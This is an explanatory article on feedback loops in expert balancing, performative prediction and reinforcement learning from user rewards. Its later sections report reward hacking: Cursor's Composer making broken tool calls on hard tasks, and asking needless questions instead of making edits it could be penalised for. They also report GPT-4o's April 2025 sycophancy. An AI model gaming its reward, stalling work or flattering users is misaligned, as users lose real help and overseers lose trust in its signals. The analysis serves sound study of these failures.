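A MaxVio of 211.19 means that about 83% of the tokens in a batch went to one expert out of 768. The loss-free rule's large overloads came early in training. By the end, its busiest experts were only slightly more overloaded than ID Balancing's, so the early peaks came from a slow response rather than growing oscillation. The loss-free rule can lower a busy expert's bias by only 0.001 per batch, however large the overload, while the positive feedback continues. At an overload of 15 times the fair share, ID Balancing's integral term alone lowers the bias by 0.09. Underuse lasted much longer than the peaks. With three experts per token, the loss-free rule left the least-used expert in an average layer about 75% below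 its fair share over the last 1,000 steps, compared with 53% for ID Balancing.

The loss-free rule might have done better with a larger step at the start. Jin and colleagues kept the step at 0.001, the value in DeepSeek's V3 report, but chose the gains for their own method from several candidates. The three methods that use biases also predicted text almost equally well.

Quantile Balancing did better in a harder test, in which the learning rate stayed at 2.3 times its usual peak throughout training. Its worst MaxVio was 2.96, against 11.97 for ID Balancing and 72.54 for the loss-free rule. With a stronger auxiliary loss in this test, the balance got worse and the runs ended early. In another test of Quantile Balancing, each bias moved only part of the way to its new target. This damping reduced the biases' drift late in training but slowed the correction of early imbalances.

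### Whether the derivative term helps

Hou and Yurtsever found that adding a derivative term to integral control made it worse at every gain they tried. With 64 experts, MaxVio rose from 0.40 to 0.52 with a small derivative gain and to 1.47 with a gain ten times larger. Jin and colleagues, however, report that their derivative term improves early balance.

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same name for two different rules. The standard derivative term adds the latest change in error to the bias for one step only, while ID Balancing adds each change permanently. Without the gate, these changes would sum to the current error, and the term would be what Hou and Yurtsever call proportional control. Proportional control also made their results worse.

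When an expert's shortfall rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and falls back to 0.1, the gate lets the rule correct for the rise but not for the fall. The two corrections would otherwise cancel, so the bias ends up higher, much as if the integral gain had been briefly larger. The gate also stays closed whenever the error crosses zero, so the rule doesn't respond to the step-by-step alternation that an ordinary derivative term amplifies.

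The two papers also cover different stages of training. Jin and colleagues found the benefit mainly in the first 5,000 steps. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, the derivative term reduced average MaxVio from 0.91 to 0.86. Over the last 1,000 steps, integral control alone was slightly better, at 0.69 against 0.70, and its worst value over the whole run was slightly lower, at 14.96 against 15.33. The derivative term increased overload in an extra module that learns to predict several tokens ahead. Hou and Yurtsever averaged over the 2,000 steps just before the data switch and the last 2,000 steps of training, so they would have missed a benefit limited to the start.

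Noise may also explain some of the difference. Hou and Yurtsever used batches of 16 text sequences, while Jin and colleagues used 1,024. A single unusual document can noticeably change the load in a small batch, and a derivative term responds to that change even though it will be gone in the next batch. But the models also differ in their number of experts and type of score, and neither paper tests the other's derivative term, so their results cannot separate these causes.

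Results in both papers support making the integral term's step proportional to the error instead of fixed. With 768 experts, this change reduced the worst MaxVio from 211.19 to 14.96, before any derivative term was added. Each paper tests its own method, but the small improvement in balance that Wang and colleagues saw in 2024 also supports this finding.

### What balancing costs the model

An even load is not always good for a model's predictions, because some kinds of knowledge are needed more often than others. Hou and Yurtsever took OLMoE, a fully trained open model with 64 experts per layer, and trained it further on code alone. They then tested it on code, text like its earlier training data, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

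| Balancing | MaxVio on code | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier data | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on code | – | 2.40 | 5.46 | 0.55 |
| None | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 0.50 |
| Auxiliary loss, α = 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 0.49 |
| Auxiliary loss, α = 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 | 0.46 |
| Loss-free rule | 1.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 0.46 |
| Integral control | 0.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 | 0.46 |

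All the models forgot some of what they had learned, but those with balanced loads forgot more. After five times as much training on code, perplexity on earlier data was 8.19 with integral control and 7.53 without balancing. Integral control did less harm than the auxiliary loss at a similar level of balance.

Hou and Yurtsever suspect that balancing sends code to experts that hold older knowledge and overwrites that knowledge. Such experts can matter even if the router seldom selects them. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping only the most-used 75% of experts reduced performance by more than 10%.

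But another of their tests suggests that, in the shorter run, the model kept most of its older knowledge. When they set the biases to zero after training, integral control's perplexity on earlier data fell from 7.39 to 7.20, slightly below that of the model without balancing. Most of the extra loss in this run therefore came from sending tokens to less suitable experts during the test. Without the biases, however, the load on code became uneven again. In a second experiment, which first let the balancer settle on the earlier data, removing the biases closed about two thirds of the gap.

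An operator can also adjust the biases more gently during further training. DeepSeek freezes them at that stage, which stops the feedback. Jin and colleagues found that frozen biases left MaxVio between 6 and 7 in a model with 768 experts, while full gains gave the highest prediction error. Gains a thousand times smaller reduced MaxVio to about 1.4 and kept the prediction error within 0.001 of the frozen model's. They compared prediction error only on the new training data, so the effect of the smaller gains on forgetting remains unknown.

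## Predictors retrained on data that their own predictions changed

When Lodestar's predictor took over the routing of requests, its choices put the cluster into conditions its training data did not cover. Any predictor whose output people act on can have the same problem. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give two hospital examples. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, staff may arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The feedback is negative in the first case, because a higher predicted risk lowers the actual risk, and positive in the second.

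Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave a mathematical account of this kind of loop in *Performative Prediction*. In performative prediction, deploying a model changes the data its owner will use to train the next version. Some of the change can come from people gaming the model, as when loan applicants alter their payment patterns to look creditworthy. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the data can also change without gaming. For example, drivers who believe a traffic forecast can jam the road it recommends.

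Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. Owners usually respond to changed data by retraining, which means that

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) on data from D(θ(t)).

A stable model is one that retraining reproduces, so it is an equilibrium of this loop. An optimal model has the lowest average loss on the data it causes. The two can differ because retraining finds the best θ for the latest data, although a different θ would have produced different data. The basic framework assumes that the data depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones.

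### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

εβ/γ < 1.

The three symbols describe the data and the loss:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters change by Δ, the data move by at most εΔ, where the distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance that the points must travel to turn one set into the other.
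- β describes the loss's smoothness. If a data point or θ changes by some amount, the slope of the loss with respect to θ changes by at most β times that amount, so a small β means a smooth loss.
- γ is the loss's curvature. Each unit of movement in θ changes the slope by at least γ, so the loss has a definite lowest point.

The condition comes from comparing two models that differ by Δ. Their data differ by at most εΔ, so the slope of the average loss at any given θ differs by at most βεΔ. Because the curvature is at least γ, this difference moves the lowest point of the loss by at most βεΔ/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ, which later papers call ρ and which is an upper limit on the size of the loop multiplier. If ρ is 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves each round, so it shrinks at least a thousandfold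 in ten rounds.

Retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ, where ε is positive. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. The best θ is −1 when y is positive and 1 when y is negative. Retraining therefore moves θ from one end of its range to the other every round, however weakly the data depend on θ.

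### Three forecasts of a crowd

Suppose a website publishes one number, θ, as its forecast of attendance at a weekly event, in thousands above the usual level. People react to the forecast, so that average attendance is 1 + cθ. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast for a given set of data is its average, and retraining gives

θ(t+1) = 1 + c · θ(t).

The equilibrium is 1/(1 − c) and the loop multiplier is c. For squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is |c|, so the theorem guarantees convergence when c lies between −1 and 1. The table also shows partial updates, in which the site moves its forecast only halfway to the new average.

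| c | Update | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Full | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| −1.2 | Full | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −0.49 | 1.59 | −0.90 |
| −1.2 | Half | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| 1.2 | Full | 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | 7.44 | 9.93 |
| 1.2 | Half | 0 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.66 | 2.32 | 3.05 | 3.86 |

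At c = 0.5, a forecast of a crowd attracts some more people, and the forecasts settle at 2. At c = −1.2, a forecast of a crowd keeps people away, and the forecasts swing more and more widely around 0.45. At c = 1.2, the forecasts rise without limit, away from an equilibrium at −5.

Half updates change the multiplier from c to (1 + c)/2, by the damping formula. This turns −1.2 into −0.1, so the swings die out almost at once. But it turns 1.2 into 1.1, so the forecasts still diverge, though more slowly. The theorem applies equally to both cases because ρ is 1.2 in each. An owner who knows only that ρ is too large therefore can't tell whether damping would help.

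Gradient descent, the usual way to train large models, makes partial updates of this kind if the owner deploys the model after every step. The 2020 paper proved that gradient descent converges only under a stricter condition, which in the attendance example requires c to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and left open whether that condition was necessary. Later work proved that gradient descent with shrinking steps converges whenever ρ is below 1. In the attendance example, small enough steps lead to convergence for any c below 1, including −1.2.

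In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) trained each new model on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. They proved that this converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone, and they observed faster convergence on several benchmarks.

### Evidence from a simulation and from schools

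Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that classifies loan applicants. They used records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset and let the applicants alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Each applicant shifted these three features by ε times their weights in the model, in the direction that lowered the predicted chance of default, while the real chance stayed the same. When ε was small, retraining converged within a few rounds. When ε was large, retraining did not converge, and in a version with two features the successive models oscillated.

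The simulation also shows that the theorems are cautious. Gradient descent converged at small values of ε, although every value tested was too large for the paper's guarantee to apply. When the guarantee's condition isn't met, retraining may fail on some problem with the same constants, but not necessarily on the one being studied.

The applicants in this study are real, but a formula generates their reactions, so the oscillation is a property of the simulation. Evidence from deployed predictors mostly concerns the effect of predictions on outcomes, which is the first half of the loop. Schools in Wisconsin, for example, use a model to identify students at risk of dropping out and help those whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a finding that graduation rates jump at this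 cutoff. If so, the predictions affect whether students graduate. Showing that the loop oscillates would require a record of successive retrained models whose changes alternate in direction, and grounds for ruling out outside causes such as a yearly cycle.

### A stable model can be the worst choice

In the attendance example, the stable forecast is also optimal, because the forecast moves the average outcome but not the spread around it. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how a stable forecast can fail to be optimal. In one version, each coin has a label x, which is 1 or −1, and lands heads with probability ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx. The model predicts ½ + θx, and the loss is again squared error.

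The stable model, with θ = 0.25, predicts a 75% chance of heads for coins with x = 1, and 75% of them land heads. The optimal model, with θ = ⅓, predicts an 83% chance for the same coins, but only 77% land heads. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coins more biased and so easier to predict. Retraining would correct the exaggeration and so increase the loss.

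The gap between stable and optimal models is small when the data respond weakly to the model's predictions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that even when the response is weak enough for retraining to converge, it can converge to the model with the highest loss if ρ is between ½ and 1.

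A platform that promotes a video could be in this position. Suppose promotion at level θ, from 0 to 10, costs θ²/2 and earns θz, where z is the return per unit. Promotion makes the video popular, so z is 0.8θ. If the platform starts at 10, it measures a return of 8. Treating that return as fixed, it calculates that the best level is 8. The return then falls to 6.4, so the platform cuts promotion to 6.4, and it keeps cutting towards zero, where it earns nothing. Yet at any constant level its profit would be 0.3θ², which is greatest at 10. Here ρ is 0.8, so the loop settles smoothly, and a chart of the promotion level would not show the problem.

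Optimal models are also harder to find and recognise than stable ones. To check that a model is stable, its owner can deploy it, retrain on the resulting data and see whether this produces the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking whether a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each evaluated on the data that its own deployment would produce.

### Stability for a mixture of models

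Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose, in an oversimplified version of the Wisconsin system, that schools help every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below one half, that students who get help always graduate, and that those who don't never do. If the model gives every student the same prediction θ, everyone graduates when θ is below one half and no one does otherwise, so every possible prediction is wrong. This example, adapted from one in the 2020 paper, works like the all-or-nothing rules that made routers oscillate.

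Farina and Perdomo show that such cases become manageable if the owner draws a model at random from a collection for each prediction. They call the collection a stable mixture if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that result from using the collection. This property is weaker than the original one because each model in the mixture may do badly on the data it would produce if used alone.

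Their theorem uses regret, the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round tends to zero, even if an adversary picks each round's data after seeing the model. People who react to a model cannot produce harder data than such an adversary, so if an owner runs any no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then mixes the T models equally, the mixture is stable to within the average regret. The proof requires a bounded loss but no assumption about how the data respond.

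Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest round, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss has curvature. In the school example, this method sets θ to the share of students so far who graduated.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ, latest data only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| θ, all past data | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

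Retraining on all past data damps the updates more strongly over time, because round t moves θ only 1/t of the way towards the newest outcome. The predictions settle near one half, but θ still crosses the cutoff every round, so everyone gets help one year and nobody does the next, exactly as under plain retraining. Outcomes stop swinging only when the schools use the mixture, which gives each student a randomly chosen model and so helps about half of them in any year.

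The guarantee also permits runaway drift up to a limit. If the website in the attendance example caps its forecasts at 10 and c is 1.2, a forecast of 10 leads to an average attendance of 13. No forecast within the cap fits those data better, so a model stuck at the cap counts as stable. Farina and Perdomo write that their result explains why common algorithms avoid runaway feedback loops, but by this they mean endless cycles of retraining.

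The same theorem covers several owners whose models affect the same data, such as competing navigation apps, if each runs a no-regret algorithm. Earlier results for this case required a condition on the combined strength of all the feedback, which gets harder to meet as more owners join. Both the main theorem and this extension are supported only by proof, not by experiments.

### Fewer deployments

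A no-regret algorithm may need hundreds of rounds, and each round requires deploying a new model. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. They present a method that finds a stable mixture in about d · log(1/τ) deployments, ignoring smaller factors, where d is the number of parameters and τ is the permitted error. The loss must be convex, meaning it never curves downwards, and the parameters must lie in a bounded range. The method again allows the data to respond to the deployed model in any way.

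The data from each deployment would push the model's parameters in some direction. The method discards the part of the range in the opposite direction, then tries a model near the middle of what is left. With a single parameter, this is bisection. In the school example, θ = 0.5 produces no graduates, which pushes θ down, so the method discards everything above 0.5. It then tries 0.25, where everyone graduates, discards everything below that, and goes on to 0.375, 0.438, 0.469 and 0.484. After these six deployments, it gives roughly equal weight to 0.5 and 0.484, and the mixture is stable to within about 0.008. Retraining on all past data takes about 360 rounds to do as well.

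Farina and Perdomo prove that, for some ways the data can change in response to predictions, any algorithm needs nearly as many deployments as theirs to reach high accuracy. The number of deployments grows with d, so their method suits a credit score with twenty features far better than a neural network with millions of parameters.

They also prove that if ρ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in a mixture, using their weights, gives a single model that is stable in the older sense. This works even at ρ = 1, where plain retraining can alternate forever. In the attendance example with c = −1, for instance, the forecasts go 0, 1, 0, 1, while the stable forecast is 0.5. They did not test these results on data either.

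### What retraining converges to

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers feedback of any strength and asks what the loop ends up measuring. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video, and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Hardt assumes that the average watch time of a video is

s + c · f,

where f is the prediction, c is the strength of the feedback, and s is a stable signal such as the video's quality, which does not depend on the model. For a single video with s = 1, this is the attendance example.

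Hardt adds a penalty of δf² to the squared error, which makes large predictions costly. Retraining then gives

f(t+1) = (s + c · f(t))/(1 + δ).

The loop multiplier is now c/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty stabilises feedback of any strength. Unlike damping, the penalty also stops runaway drift, because it moves the equilibrium to s/(1 + δ − c). With c = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.8, and videos with signals of 1 and 2 settle at predictions of 3.3 and 6.7. Average watch times are then 5 and 10, so each prediction is a third too low. But the second video still scores twice as high as the first, which is enough to rank them. Hardt claims that retraining finds the stable signal up to a scale factor, even when the model influences the outcome more than the signal does.

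If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment instead of adding a penalty. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions converge to the signal for any positive c, unless they start exactly opposite to it. Convergence slows as the feedback grows. When the model contributes 90% of the outcome and quality 10%, predictions that start at a right angle to quality (unrelated to it) come within 10 degrees of it after at most 24 rounds.

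An owner can also find the stable forecast without waiting for retraining to settle. Each change in the prediction is c/(1 + δ) times the one before, so three successive models are enough to calculate c. In the attendance example with c = −1.2, the unpenalised forecasts begin 0, 1, −0.2. The changes are 1 and −1.2, which gives c = −1.2, s = 1 and a stable forecast of 0.45. The same calculation on archived models could test a deployed system for oscillation. It is reliable only if the signal and the feedback stay constant from round to round, as Hardt acknowledges, and the ratio would be sensitive to noise if the prediction changed only slightly.

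When c is above 1, this shortcut gives perverse predictions. Without a penalty, the stable predictions are s/(1 − c), so for c = 1.2 and signals of 1 and 2, they are −5 and −10. These satisfy the definition of stability, but they are negative watch times and rank the worse video first. The penalised predictions are biased but more useful.

The claim about quality also depends on c being the same for every video. Suppose two videos both have a signal of 1, but c is 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second because promotion affects the second video's audience much more. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1.25 and 5. A third video with twice the signal and a c of 0.2 would settle at 2.5 and rank below the second. Hardt's formulas allow c to vary, and he notes that the equilibrium then need not be proportional to the signal. The platform would then rank videos partly by how much promotion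 affects their audiences. Hardt supports the theory with proofs, not platform data.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier versions wrote, with human text as the stable signal. If each new training set is 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per round and halves in about seven rounds. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds new batches in the same proportions, the error after t rounds falls only as t to the power −0.1, so the total number of rounds must eventually grow about a thousandfold for each halving. Both calculations assume unlimited data and a model that fits the data perfectly. Under those assumptions, a model trained only on its own output never changes, but in earlier work that Hardt cites, repeated training on generated text made models degenerate.

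## Training a language model on rewards drawn from its own outputs

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the rewards come from people's reactions to those answers, every change to the model also changes the reactions it learns from next. The reward here is a proxy reward, a measurable score that the model is trained to maximise in place of what its designers want. Reward hacking means raising that score in ways that do not serve the designers' purpose.

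### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it to users, whose reactions are used to train the next one.

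Coding models usually train in simulated environments, which can imitate a programmer's computer well but the programmer much less well. Live training avoids this problem. The short cycle also keeps feedback delay low, so the data come from the version Cursor is training or one close to it. Jackson and colleagues say older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

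In a test that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The rise in kept edits is also hard to interpret if it is a share of the edits Composer made. For example, if Composer makes 80 safe edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep half, users keep 82% overall. If Composer then stops making risky edits, the share rises to 90%, but users lose 10 edits they would have kept.

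### Broken commands and unnecessary questions

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with broken tool calls, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and Composer succeeds at a task 30% of the time. A genuine attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Broken calls were discarded, so nothing made them less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, broken calls can gain some of the probability that genuine attempts lose. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

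The second failure was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a clarifying question contained no code to penalise, so Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, Jackson and colleagues write, "the incentive never reverses", and the editing rate falls sharply if nobody intervenes.

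A simple model shows the effect of that missing reversal. Suppose 5% of responses are questions and each training cycle multiplies the odds of a question by 1.5. In the second row of the table, this factor shrinks as questions become more common, because users tire of them, and it falls below 1 once questions exceed 20% of responses.

| Questions as a percentage of responses | Start | Cycle 2 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 6 | Cycle 8 | Cycle 10 | Cycle 12 |
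|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive never reverses | 5 | 10.6 | 21.0 | 37.5 | 57.4 | 75.2 | 87.2 |
| Incentive reverses at 20% | 5 | 10.0 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 19.9 |

The first row shows runaway drift. A model that never asks questions is at an equilibrium, but the loop multiplier there is 1.5, so a few questions soon become many. The feedback is positive because each cycle reinforces the questions the model already asks. At five hours per cycle, most responses would be questions within two days. In the second row, the loop has another equilibrium at 20%, where the multiplier is about 0.57, and it settles there. The two rows are almost the same after two cycles, so an early look at the editing rate would not show which kind of incentive was at work.

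Composer's real learning rule is more complicated, but any rule that follows an incentive that never reverses will keep moving the model in the same direction. Damping the updates with smaller training steps would have delayed the decline but not stopped it. Cursor caught the problem by monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas users who need working code are less forgiving, so each hack serves as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But the reward function favoured the needless questions, so the reward could not have revealed the problem, and someone had to watch the editing rate as well.

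Cursor expects Composer to take on longer tasks and to return to the user only every few hours. Feedback on a finished task should be clearer than feedback on a single edit, but it may arrive after a newer version has replaced the one that did the work.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

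The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable answers.

A combined reward can switch from favouring one answer to favouring another without a large change in any single reward. Suppose a balanced answer scores 0.8 on the other signals and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a tenth of the weight, the balanced answer wins by 0.78 to 0.63. If they carry half, the flattering one wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Once ratings carry more than 40% of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, and training favours it every time the two compete.

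OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. It tried the update on a small number of users, and their ratings, preferences between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

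It is unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, may each have played a part. It did not publish the reward weights or a comparison with the ratings removed. The episode also covers only one update, so it shows that training moved the model in a bad direction, but not that more rounds of feedback would have pushed it further. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ratings given weeks later could penalise flattery that pleased users at first, but they would also lengthen the feedback delay.

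### Reward models and unfamiliar answers

People cannot rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict human preferences. They first train a language model to imitate good examples. That model then generates pairs of answers, people choose the better answer in each pair, and the reward model is trained on their choices. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

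Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's reward minus B's. A difference of 1 implies that 73% of people prefer A, and a difference of 2 implies 88%.

The reward model was trained only on answers from the original language model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the language model's answers move further from those originals during training, so the predicted rewards become inaccurate. The score keeps rising while quality, as people would judge it, stagnates or falls. This is called overoptimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law. Under the paper's assumptions, even unlimited data from the original model might not fix this, because a reward model of limited capacity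 that is the best fit for the old answers may not be the best fit for the new ones.

Many developers therefore repeat the procedure. They collect comparisons between the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and then train the language model again. The reward model is now trained on current answers, but the language model's behaviour also determines what the reward model learns.

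### The missing part of the gradient

Retraining on those answers can lead to what Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, call alignment collapse. Let θ stand for the language model's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the average predicted reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the reward model retrains fully after each change, its parameters are a function of the language model's, φ*(θ). By the chain rule, J changes with θ at the rate

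∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The first term shows how the language model can score better under the current reward model. The second accounts for how a change in its answers would alter the next reward model, and therefore the scores. Standard training uses only the first term, so it treats the reward model as fixed.

This can go wrong even in a one-dimensional example with constants from the paper's linear experiment. Suppose answers differ only in their length y, and their true quality, 10e^(−0.3(y − 2)²), is highest at y = 2. The reward model can predict only a multiple of the length, wy, and a penalty of 0.1y² discourages long answers. In each round, the language model moves to the length that maximises the predicted reward minus the penalty, which is 5w when w is fixed. The reward model then takes a small step, with a learning rate of 0.005, to reduce its error on answers of that length.

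| Round | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.11 | 3.09 | 3.72 | 3.91 | 3.96 |
| Predicted reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| True quality | 7.4 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The predicted reward rises throughout, while true quality rises at first and then falls by two thirds. At the equilibrium, the reward model correctly scores the language model's answers, but it still predicts that longer answers would be better because its predictions follow a straight line through zero, which cannot turn downwards. Only the penalty keeps the language model from producing longer answers. If its training accounted for the reward model's retraining, the length would be about 1.94, where quality is almost 10.

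Gauthier and colleagues derive the two-part gradient under three assumptions:

- The possible prompts and answers form a closed and bounded set.
- All the functions are smooth, and every answer always has some chance of appearing.
- The reward model's loss has positive curvature everywhere, as in the retraining theorem for predictors.

The paper acknowledges that the third assumption does not hold for large neural networks. In a small network checked at 81 points during training, the assumption failed every time.

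### Putting the missing part back

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the missing term to the reward. The exact term would require inverting a matrix far too large for a real model. A simpler version for squared error adds

−γ · (predicted reward − true quality) · G²,

where γ sets the strength and G measures how sensitive the prediction is to the reward model's parameters. Answers that the reward model overrates lose reward, and answers that it underrates gain some.

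This version requires the true quality, which developers do not know. A third version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the difference between two successive reward models. If retraining lowers the predicted reward of an answer from 6 to 5, the earlier prediction was probably too high, so the correction is negative. The correction responds to the latest change, much like a derivative term in expert balancing.

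The version of the correction that knows the true quality was tested in two artificial settings. In the first, an action had 50 dimensions, of which only three affected quality, and the reward model was linear. Over 300 rounds, standard training increasingly exploited the other 47 dimensions and quality fell, while the corrected version came close to the best possible result. In the second, the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Standard training first moved towards the best action and then drifted away. The correction prevented the drift, and the result held across five random starts.

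Two changes also helped in the second setting without the correction. A reward model with 256-unit layers largely eliminated the collapse, and so did keeping all past data, at least enough for standard training to approach the best result. Keeping only the latest 500 examples did not reliably help. The collapse therefore depended on the missing term and also on a reward model that was too small for its task or had lost its older examples.

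The last experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the model generated eight answers to a prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. Another AI model then judged the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual honesty.

| Correction compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
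|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the true preference | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |

Only the lookahead version would be practical, and its advantage was small, with a win rate of 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The "true preference" came from a frozen copy of the original Llama model, which rated answers by how well it could predict their words. The stronger correction may therefore have worked partly by keeping answers close to those of the original model. These comparisons show an improvement over standard training, but they don't show that standard training had collapsed. All the models scored about 49% on a test of general knowledge.

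### Why fresh comparisons usually help

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated training more directly, running the whole procedure for four rounds with a language model of 410 million parameters. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices on 1,000 prompts per round.

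Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the small reward models agreed more closely with the judge. After one round, a language model that had moved far from its starting point received negative scores from the judge, whereas after four rounds, models that had moved equally far received positive scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

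The best method trained each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restarted the language model from its original state each time. Keeping all past data had also helped in the artificial experiments by Gauthier and colleagues. Restarting removes any faults the language model developed in earlier rounds, but it also limits how far training can improve the model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, using a sample of past comparisons, it became overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, so a better reward model cannot always undo the effects of an earlier one.

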